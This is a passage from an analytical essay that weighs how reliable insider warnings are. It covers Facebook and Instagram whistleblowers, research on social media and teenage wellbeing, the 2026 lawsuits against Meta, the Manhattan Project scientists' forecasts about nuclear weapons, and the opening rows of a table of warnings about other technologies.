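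In November 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said at an Axios event that the founders had knowingly been "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". He added that God only knew what it was doing to children's brains. The same month Chamath Palihapitiya, who had once led user growth at Facebook, told Stanford business students that he felt "tremendous guilt" and that the "dopamine-driven feedback loops" he had helped create were destroying how society works.

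Parker could speak first-hand about what the founders intended. But he had stepped down in 2005, four years before the Like button and five before Instagram, so he had no inside knowledge of the products that teenagers were using in 2017. In his remark about children's brains, he admitted that he didn't know. Palihapitiya had left in 2011, as Facebook pointed out when his talk became news, and he soon added that he thought Facebook was a force for good. Neither man released any documents, and both fit Farrell's description of repentant executives well.

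Tristan Harris fits this pattern less well. In 2013, while still at Google, he circulated slides urging his colleagues to respect users' attention. After leaving, he compared the smartphone to a slot machine in the essay *How Technology Is Hijacking Your Mind* (2016). He cited Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist whose book *Addiction by Design* (2012) examined machine gambling in Las Vegas. Harris, perhaps the best-known insider, therefore drew on an outsider's research for his comparison, and he had never worked at Facebook or Instagram.

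### Records and first-hand reports

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, had a much more specific complaint. When the company fired her in 2020, she wrote a long memo saying she had found networks of fake accounts and pages that politicians used to manufacture support, and had waited months for anyone to act. One network promoted the president of Honduras. Facebook had removed it in July 2019 and publicly linked it to someone who managed social media for the Honduran government, which confirms the core of her story. She turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 because accepting it would have limited what she could say.

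Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to The Wall Street Journal in 2021. After she testified to the Senate, Facebook replied that she had worked at the company for less than two years and had told senators more than six times that she had not worked on the subject in question. These are fair reasons to discount her opinions about teenagers, but not the documents.

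Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to help survey teenagers about their experiences on Instagram. In one survey, which he made public in 2023, about 13% of users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta, Facebook's parent company, preferred to publish the share of views that went to rule-breaking content, which was tiny. Both figures can be accurate, because if one post in 2,000 is abusive, a teenager who sees 300 posts a day will see about one abusive post a week.

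The claims of more recent defectors are harder to settle:

- Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director and the author of *Careless People* (2025), told senators that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt worthless and had let advertisers take advantage of it. A document that The Australian obtained in 2017 supports the first part. Facebook denied the second, saying that it had never offered tools to target people by their emotional state.
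- Jason Sattizahn, who researched virtual reality at Meta, said that a teenage boy in Germany told him adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in the company's virtual worlds, and that a manager then ordered the recording deleted. Meta answered that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent. Without the recording, nobody outside can check what the boy said.
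- Cayce Savage, another former virtual reality researcher, testified alongside Sattizahn in September 2025 that Meta had discouraged research into harm to children. Meta said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. That figure does not show which studies the company turned down or altered.

### The Instagram slides

The best-known document Haugen leaked was a 2019 presentation with a slide headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) reported it in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, and people soon routinely cited the figure as a fact about social media.

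The researchers had surveyed Instagram users, first asking whether they had recently experienced any of twelve problems, such as loneliness, anxiety or feeling bad about their bodies. They then asked those who had whether Instagram made the problem better or worse or had no effect. Among teenage girls with body image problems, 32% said Instagram made them worse, 22% said it made them better and 46% said it had no effect.

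The "one in three" figure therefore applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, not to all girls. If half of all girls on Instagram felt that way, 16% of all girls on Instagram would have said that it made the problem worse and 11% that it made it better.

Meta's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, also objected in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that on the other eleven problems, more of the affected girls had said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The newspaper had led with the worst of the twelve results. Readers could not see this until Meta published the slides, with its own annotations, two weeks after the story.

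Meta also wrote in those annotations, correctly, that the survey could not support claims about cause. The researchers had no comparison group of girls who did not use Instagram. A girl who feels bad about her body may be wrong about why, particularly if she has read that Instagram is to blame. Instagram may also be affecting her in ways she no longer notices.

But the slides are good evidence that many unhappy girls thought Instagram was making things worse, and that Meta's staff took this seriously enough to write "we make". Someone there had evidently stated as fact a causal claim that the company later said its data could not support. As with the tobacco files, this matters most for judging whether the company was candid with the public.

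Outsiders had reached a similar result two years before Instagram's researchers wrote their slide. In 2017 the Royal Society for Public Health, a British charity, published *#StatusOfMind*, a free report for which it had asked 1,479 people aged 14 to 24 how five platforms affected their health and wellbeing. Instagram ranked worst overall, and body image was one of its poorest scores. The survey had much the same weakness as Meta's, because it relied on what young people thought was affecting them.

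### What outside researchers have found about cause

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys covering more than 350,000 teenagers. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about:

$$\sqrt{0.004} \approx 0.06$$

Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with wellbeing than screen use did. Critics, including the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, replied that the analysis combined television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link is considerably stronger for girls on social media. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the apps make girls unhappy or unhappy girls spend more time on them.

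Three studies by economists come closer to establishing causation. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen people to leave Facebook. Allcott and colleagues (2025) did the same on a much larger scale, with Meta's cooperation, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared American colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later.

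| Study | Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues | Four weeks off Facebook in 2018 | Wellbeing up 0.09 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks off Facebook in 2020, compared with one week off | Emotional state up 0.06 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks off Instagram in 2020, compared with one week off | Emotional state up 0.04 |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges that got Facebook earlier or later, from 2004 | Mental health down 0.085 |

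An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. That effect is much smaller than Parker's or Palihapitiya's language suggested, but it is not zero, and all four estimates are in the same direction.

A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. If leaving Instagram improved well-being by one standard deviation for one person in twenty and did nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. In the 2020 experiment, women aged 18 to 24 seemed to account for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram, although the researchers treated that result as exploratory.

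None of these studies tested young teenagers, which is a large gap given how much of the argument is about them. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that phones and social media transformed childhood between about 2010 and 2015 and caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety. He also objects that experiments on individuals could miss the benefit of everyone leaving social media together, because a girl who gives up Instagram while all her friends stay on it may be left out. This is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test.

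The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in her 2024 *Nature* review of the book that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects but found only small or inconsistent ones, or none. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, had concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. The insiders' strongest causal claim, that the apps caused a general crisis in teenage mental health, therefore remains disputed, though the weaker claim that they make some users somewhat unhappier is probably true.

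Meta had its own evidence on whether Facebook causes harm. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study with the survey firm Nielsen in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs said Meta dropped the project and withheld the result, while Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. By then, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had already published a similar finding from a longer experiment. The leaked study therefore added little to the science on Facebook, though the public learned a good deal about Meta from it.

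### How much the engineers knew about addiction

Engineers who say that a feature keeps people on an app for longer often have excellent evidence. Technology companies routinely give a new feature to a random group of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. An engineer who has seen the results of such a test for autoplay knows more about its effect on viewing time than almost any outside scientist.

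Calling an app "addictive" is a stronger claim than saying people use it a lot, because it implies that they keep using it when they would rather stop or when it is hurting them. Minutes per day don't show whether a teenager is enjoying herself or wishes she could put the phone down. Victor DeNoble drew a similar distinction about the rats he studied at Philip Morris.

Outsiders again produced the best measurement of the difference. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some smartphone users to cut their use and gave some a tool for setting their own limits. People who had been paid continued to use their phones less after the payments ended, which is consistent with use being habit-forming, and many people voluntarily set limits. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That supports the engineers' suspicion, but it also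 implies that most social media use is more or less intended.

Facebook seems to have harmed students' mental health even when it was spreading from campus to campus, before it had a Like button or an endlessly scrolling feed. Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely reason is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. If so, removing the features that engineers now regret might leave much of the harm in place.

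Béjar's testimony in August 2026 also mixed knowledge and interpretation. He called autoplay, infinite scroll and like counters "inherently unsafe for teenagers", and said Instagram's tools for taking breaks were "designed to fail", according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). He argued that most people never switch on an optional setting, and compared this to having to turn on a car's airbag before every trip. He was well placed to know that few teenagers used the tools, but low use alone does not establish that Instagram intended them to fail.

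George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team, came closer to establishing it. He testified that the team had asked for break reminders to be on by default for younger teenagers, and that managers refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". The core metrics were how long and how often people used the app. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, also reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected that the lawyers were focusing on one feature among many, and that the company turned the reminders on by default for teenagers after it launched separate teen accounts in 2024. Volichenko's account shows that Meta once put usage ahead of a particular safety measure, but not that anyone wanted the measure to fail.

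### What the juries heard

Insiders and outsiders had largely separate roles in the 2026 trials. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let ten of eleven proposed doctors and researchers testify for the plaintiffs but barred them from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*. The plaintiffs had to rely on company documents and witnesses to show what the companies intended. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, thought such evidence indispensable. When Meta asked her to exclude evidence about its failure to warn users, she answered that granting the motion would "effectively disembowel the case", MLex reports.

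The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said that compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube since childhood had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers showed jurors an internal Meta memo reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Meta replied that she had suffered abuse at home and that none of her therapists had blamed social media (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

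On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, of which Meta's share was $4.2 million. Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently dissented. WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) explains that Kaley had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. The judge also told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen, because American law shields companies from liability for what users post. This makes the verdict hard to apply to the scientific question, since a psychologist who wanted to know why a girl felt bad about her body would start with the pictures she had been looking at.

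Kuhl denied both companies a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, saying that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) describes YouTube's challenge.

New Mexico's case against Meta, over the safety of children on its platforms, depended less on defectors. Béjar and another former executive, Brian Boland, both testified, but state investigators had also gathered evidence by posing as children online and recording the sexual solicitations they received. In March, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In August, a judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the platforms, and Meta said it would appeal, according to Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Any outside critic with a phone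 and enough time could use the investigators' method, which produced the kind of first-hand evidence that usually comes from insiders.

Béjar was also the first witness when four states took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and argued that his opinions went beyond the scope of his work. That objection was reasonable for some of his testimony. He had seen the surveys and dealt with Mark Zuckerberg dozens of times, but telling jurors that they "cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids" was a judgement of character.

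Meta also objected that Béjar had used auto-deleting messaging apps to discuss the case with former colleagues. Jewish World Review reports that Gonzalez Rogers rejected this objection on the eve of the trial and let him testify, and that the states planned to call six more former employees. The deleted messages are a small reason to give any agreement among the former employees less weight, because nobody can now check whether they discussed their evidence with one another.

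Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August, before the jury could reach a verdict. It will pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day.

The size of the settlement is weak evidence that Meta did wrong. In *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Ortutay and Chan (2026) note that Meta had told the court it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely, if not impossible. Yet even a 1.3% chance of paying it has an expected cost of about $18 billion, so an innocent company might have settled too. Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

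Ortutay and Chan trace the states' investigation to the 2021 newspaper stories, so Haugen's documents may have had more effect than any witness. But the investigation then obtained far more documents than she had taken.

An even larger sum came from a separate New Mexico case about what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. In September a jury found that Meta had wilfully misled users and counted 43,899,720 violations. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, or about $219 billion in total. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that on 21 October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion, growing by 15% a year until Meta pays. The case concerned whether Meta's statements were true, so the sum does not measure how much Instagram harms teenagers.

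The Oakland settlement gives the former engineers much of what they wanted. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from minors, and an independent auditor will monitor its compliance. If Meta introduced the limits in some states a few months before others, researchers could compare their teenagers to find out whether the engineers were right about the design. The comparison would also test Haidt's theory better than paying individuals to quit, because whole groups of friends would face the same limits at once.

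## The Manhattan Project scientists: how their warnings turned out

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, made their forecasts more than eighty years ago and attached dates or conditions to several of them. That makes their forecasts easier to check than the warnings of Instagram's former engineers about its design, which researchers may need years to assess. The scientists had built the weapon themselves, and some were among the best physicists alive, so if building a technology helps people foresee its effects on the world, it should have helped them.

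### How far each of them broke ranks

Of the project's scientists, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat most closely resembles a modern insider defector. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could easily refute it, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve with the cover story that he was worried about his wife.

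According to Holdren's *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He had to hide his reason, so his departure warned nobody at the time. The scientists who stayed may have been worried too. Some told him they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some hoped the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

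Other dissenters kept their jobs and wrote to the government in secret. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed first demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. Military censors inked out part of the text.

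A month later Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, organised *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which had 70 signatures, including his own. The signers, who ranged from the physicist Eugene Wigner to research assistants and a technician, asked the President not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Szilard Petition*, neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the document before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, suspects that the lists were for retaliation.

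The scientists went public after the war. In the autumn of 1945, 515 of them who had done war research at Harvard and MIT called for international control of atomic energy but did not say how it should work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy* (1945). Others founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. When its chairman proposed admitting scientists who had not worked on the bomb, some members objected that this would dilute the prestige of having been on the project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). They evidently thought the public was more likely to listen to scientists who had helped build the bomb. The enlarged federation's first publication was *One World or None* (1946), a one-dollar paperback of essays by Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr, Szilard and others, including Albert Einstein,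 who had never worked on the project.

### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, compares Americans' predictions and finds that the test surprised almost everyone, even people who had been roughly right.

Franck and colleagues wrote that other nations might need three or four years after the first demonstration of a nuclear weapon to overcome the American head start. The Soviet test came about four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. In a wartime analysis, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had also estimated that the Soviets would need three or four years, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history of the project.

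In the autumn of 1945, Groves gave three different estimates of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September he thought the Soviets would need 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need 5 to 20. In November he told the Senate that it would take 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy, and more likely 20. In December he remarked that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. Time's *World War III Preview* gave his Senate figure as 20 to 60 years, but the testimony Gordin quotes has the lower numbers.

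Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric, told senators in 1945 that the Soviet Union, which he had visited that summer, would have a bomb in about three years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Atomic Race* (1945). Official intelligence estimates were less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates from a range of 1950–53 in October 1946 to a "most probable date" of mid-1953, which the agency repeated five days before the Soviet test.

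| Forecaster and date | Time allowed | Implied date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | 3–4 years after first demonstration | August 1948 to August 1949 | Up to a year early |
| Szilard, October 1945 | 6 years | October 1951 | 2 years late |
| Groves, November 1945 | 15–20 years | 1960 to 1965 | 11–16 years late |
| Langmuir, December 1945 | About 3 years | December 1948 | 9 months early |
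| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | 5 years | 1951 | About 2 years late |
| CIA, August 1949 | About 4 years | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years late |

The scientists in the table did far better than Groves, but the table makes Franck's committee look a little better than it was. "Overcome our present head start" could mean testing one bomb or producing them in quantity, and the report's summary says only that other countries may have bombs "within ten years". Gordin thinks this vagueness was common. People who said "five years" in 1945 were often still saying it in 1947 and 1949, and few explained whether they meant a reactor, a test or a stockpile.

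The committee also expected other countries to catch up in eight or ten years if the United States kept working hard. Eight years later, Oppenheimer's *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put the Soviet Union about four years behind. The scientists were better at judging when a rival could build one bomb than how quickly it could match American production.

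Some of the project's leading scientists made much worse estimates. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviets needed at least four more years to build a bomb and that he would not be surprised if they had none before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come". When he was reminded of this in 1954, he admitted it had been a bad guess.

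Langmuir, who had worked for General Electric rather than the project, came closer than either. By March 1946 he was predicting a Soviet bomb in three to four years, according to the Levin Chronicle's *America and Russia Could Wipe Each Other Out* (1946), and that range included the true date. He had seen something of Soviet science, which probably helped more than knowing how to build an American bomb. But he also wrongly told senators that the Soviets had ample uranium, when they had to use very poor ore.

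### Why Groves was so far out

Groves knew more about the whole project than anyone else. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer, less accurate estimates of the time the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Physicists thought the hard part was the physics, which Soviet physicists could do. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, thought it was the industry. He also knew the closely guarded secret that an Anglo-American trust he had set up controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

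He asked industrialists for advice too. Houghton (2014), in *Industrial Hubris*, describes a DuPont official telling him that Soviet workers had let machinery at a Moscow ammonia plant "pound itself to death", and that the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like the American ones. On 1 June 1945 other executives gave a government committee more measured figures, each for a different way of making bomb material:

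- The president of DuPont said that a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford, Washington, would take at least four or five years if the Soviets had the basic plans.
- The president of Westinghouse thought that an electromagnetic separation plant would take at least three years to become fully operational, with help from German scientists.
- The vice-president of Union Carbide allowed at least ten years for a gas diffusion plant if the Soviets lacked America's basic knowledge.

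A country needs only one of these routes to work, so the shortest estimate matters most. The Soviets took the plutonium route, and their spies inside the Manhattan Project helped them considerably with the plans. DuPont's president was therefore fairly close, and Groves could have made a much better forecast from the advice he had.

The CIA's analysts made a similar mistake. They were nuclear physicists and engineers, and many had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They used the American timetable as a guide and estimated the Soviet uranium supply from pre-war geological surveys. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. That was at least 70 times America's entire output, and the calcium had no plausible use except making uranium metal.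 The analysts calculated that it could produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but they trusted the surveys, which were wrong, and decided that the Soviets could not have that much ore.

The scientists' prediction was right, but their reasoning was also partly wrong. Gordin points out that poor ore and ruined industry did slow the Soviet programme, as Groves expected. But Stalin could strip factories from Eastern Europe and force an impoverished population to pay for the bomb, so the physics became the part he could not speed up by terror. None of the published estimates explicitly allowed for espionage. Franck's committee did reason well about uranium, arguing that a country with a fifth of the world's land probably had some large deposits, and that relying on a shortage would be unsafe.

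The government's official advice was nearly useless for predicting when the Soviets would have the bomb. A document published by the U.S. State Department reports that the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the work had advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to build one. Stimson sensibly wrote in the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the date mattered much less than whether the Soviets would be cooperative partners once they had the bomb.

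### The arms race and the lack of a defence

The Franck Report predicted that without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. No agreement came, and Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945. The forecast was clearly right, though Soviet scientists had started work on the physics in the middle of the war.

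The committee's claim about what would cause the arms race is more doubtful. It thought that a surprise attack on Japan would start the race, and that keeping the bomb secret for longer might delay it, because other countries would have to guess whether such a weapon worked. Soviet agents had already told Moscow much of what it would otherwise have had to guess. Hiroshima may still have led Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb program, but secrecy would have delayed the race less than the committee hoped.

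The scientists' most successful forecast was that nobody would find an adequate defence. None of the contributors to *One World or None* expected one, Time reported. The physicist Louis Ridenour, an expert on radar, argued there that a good proportion of bombs would get through even the most elaborate precautions, and that a few would be enough. Suppose that an enemy sends 100 bombs and that a defence stops each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is:

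$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

Past experience of air defence was a poor guide to atomic attack. An air force that shot down 90% of ordinary bombers would have won a crushing victory, but if 100 atomic bombs were sent against 100 cities, a defence that stopped 90% of them would still leave ten cities hit on average. A defence that stopped 99% would still let at least one bomb through 63% of the time.

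Some senior officers still relied on that experience. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, predicted in Scientific American in November 1945 that every new weapon leads to a defence, and that this should hold even for the atomic bomb. Andrew McNaughton, a Canadian general and scientist, said that defences were "already clearly in sight", according to Time's *Heads Up*. The House Naval Affairs Committee circulated a claim that electronic devices could already explode atomic bombs far short of their targets. Scientists denied it at once, and even the people who had made it disowned it. Eight decades later, countries can shoot down some missiles, but no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack.

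Franck's committee badly underestimated how powerful the bomb would be. It expected a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful. Within ten years the United States had tested hydrogen bombs hundreds of times stronger. The committee worked in Chicago, while other scientists designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico, so even these insiders did not know everything about the weapon they were helping to build.

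### War unless there was international control

The gravest warning, of nuclear war, is also the hardest to judge. Franck and colleagues wrote that an arms race was "likely" to lead to nuclear war, but gave no date. Szilard's petition, which was more careful, said that if rival powers had these weapons without any control, cities everywhere would be in continuous danger of sudden annihilation. This is a claim about risk, so years without nuclear war do not prove it wrong.

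Peace is still evidence about how large the risk was. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, the chance of getting from the Soviet test in 1949 to 2026 without one is:

$$(1-p)^{77}$$

| Chance of war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

Someone who thought in 1949 that the annual risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 2% or 0.1% should now put the chance that it was 2% at about 19%, because there has been no such war. So the scientists probably exaggerated if they meant that war would almost certainly come within a decade or two. But the peace since then hardly counts against a warning of a 1% annual risk, which is more than enough to justify alarm.

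Near misses complicate this calculation. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. A one-in-three chance of war in that crisis is as much risk as 77 years with an annual risk of about 0.5%. But nobody can check his estimate, and people who see the crisis as proof that leaders back down in time would give a much lower one.

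A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. We could call the scientists' warning a false alarm only if we knew that nuclear war would not have happened even without precautions.

The main precaution the scientists proposed was international control. Governments never adopted it, and the war the scientists forecast still did not happen, which counts against the forecast. But governments took other precautions, including a hotline between Washington and Moscow, inspections of civilian reactors and limits on nuclear testing. Scientists helped with some of these. Rotblat helped to set up the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

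Fear of retaliation may have mattered more than any of this. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that *One World or None* predicted that deterrence would be much weaker and less certain than it seems to have been. Yet the book's descriptions of a destroyed city may have helped make leaders afraid. We could look for such an effect by checking whether leaders who took precautions had read and cited the warnings, but we still would not know what they would have done without the warnings.

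### Teller against Oppenheimer

The scientists who built the atomic bomb disagreed sharply about whether to build a hydrogen bomb next. During the war, Oppenheimer had wanted a vigorous effort to develop one once the atomic bomb was ready. Within weeks of Japan's defeat, he was urging the government not to build it because he thought America's existing weapons would keep the country safe enough, according to The New York Review of Books. Edward Teller, a Hungarian refugee and fierce anti-communist, had refused to work on anything but the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, and he campaigned for it after the war.

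*In any light*, Galison and Bernstein's history of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, opens with a quotation arguing that if the bomb was possible, scientists could delay it by some years but not prevent it. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had one by 1955. This fits Teller's view that the Soviets would build the weapon anyway, but it does not refute Oppenheimer, because nobody knows whether the Soviets would have held back if the Americans had.

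The two men differed much more in their politics than in their physics. As with Hinton and LeCun, both had helped create the technology, so a listener could not use that to choose between them.

Oppenheimer was by then a government adviser, so he was dissenting from inside. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he was a security risk, and Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. The commission voted four to one to strip Oppenheimer of his clearance, which ended his role in government. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, his past ties to communists and lies he had told security officers. The majority said it was not punishing him for his opinions. Whatever the commission's real reason, other advisers had seen a scientist lose his clearance after opposing a weapon. In 2022 the US energy secretary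 voided the decision, citing a flawed process.

### What the public and Congress did with the warnings

The scientists quickly became famous. Boyer, in *By the bomb's early light*, a history of how Americans reacted to the bomb, titles the part about them "From Bomb-Makers to Political Sages". *One World or None* sold 100,000 copies. A committee of atomic scientists received many thousands of letters between May 1946 and May 1947, some of them critical, according to Oregon State University's *The Response*. Almost all the Yale students in the 1951 experiment on persuasion trusted Oppenheimer as a source.

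By August 1946, 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb and few doubted its power, according to a 1940s article by Sylvia Eberhart, republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Eberhart, 2020). But when pollsters asked Americans in October 1945 to name the most important problem of the coming year, 42% said jobs and 2% said controlling the bomb.

The scientists had more success on the domestic question of who would control atomic energy. They lobbied against a bill that they feared would leave the army too much power, and Szilard testified on it. In 1946, Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead. Many politicians also wanted civilian control, so the scientists can claim only part of the credit.

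International control failed. Time's *The Atomic Age* reports that even Groves told senators that inspectors would have to be able to go "into every man's house". But the Soviet Union rejected the plan that the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. American scientists could explain to Congress why there was no secret to keep, but their prestige and knowledge of physics gave them no influence over Stalin.

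### Politics was their weak point

The Franck committee was also too optimistic about how Americans would react to the bomb. Polls had shown that the public opposed using poison gas, so the committee doubted that Americans would support dropping an atomic bomb on civilians. It was certain that once people understood the weapon, they would back every attempt to make its use impossible. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, about 85% of Americans approved of the bombings.

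Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had worked on separating uranium, predicted in *One World or None* that long before any bombs fell, Americans would lose their liberties to a rigid military dictatorship, with secret police hunting for saboteurs. The Federation of American Scientists credits him with foreseeing the fear and secrecy that the bomb would bring, but doesn't mention the dictatorship. The federation published the book, so it has some reason to judge it favorably. Even so, it calls the book's political predictions "more mixed" than its technical ones, and says that none of the contributors foresaw a world divided between two superpowers.

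Franck's committee had admitted this limit at the start of its report, saying that its members did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. Their scientific knowledge gave them good grounds for saying that secrecy would not last and that no defence was coming, but much less help in predicting what voters, generals or Stalin would do. Politicians were not reliably better, even on the technical question of when the Soviets would have the bomb. Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought in December 1945 that they might have it in two years, while Truman, according to Houghton, thought they would never match the American achievement.

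## Right and wrong warnings across other technologies

The Manhattan Project scientists were an unusually gifted group working on an unusual weapon, so their record may not be typical of insiders. To broaden the comparison, this section covers eleven warnings about other technologies. They come from people of every status, and several combined more than one type of claim.

| Date | Warning | Speaker's status | Claim type | Outcome |
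|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Irving Selikoff: asbestos gives insulation workers cancer | Outside critic | Cause | Right |
| 1974 | Paul Berg and ten other biologists: gene splicing might create dangerous microbes | Serving insiders | Forecast | No known harm, after precautions |
| 1974 | Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina: gases in spray cans will destroy ozone | Outside critics | Cause, forecast | Right, though not in every detail |
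| 1976 | Three General Electric engineers: nuclear reactors are unsafe | Insider defectors | Fact seen, cause, forecast | Partly right |
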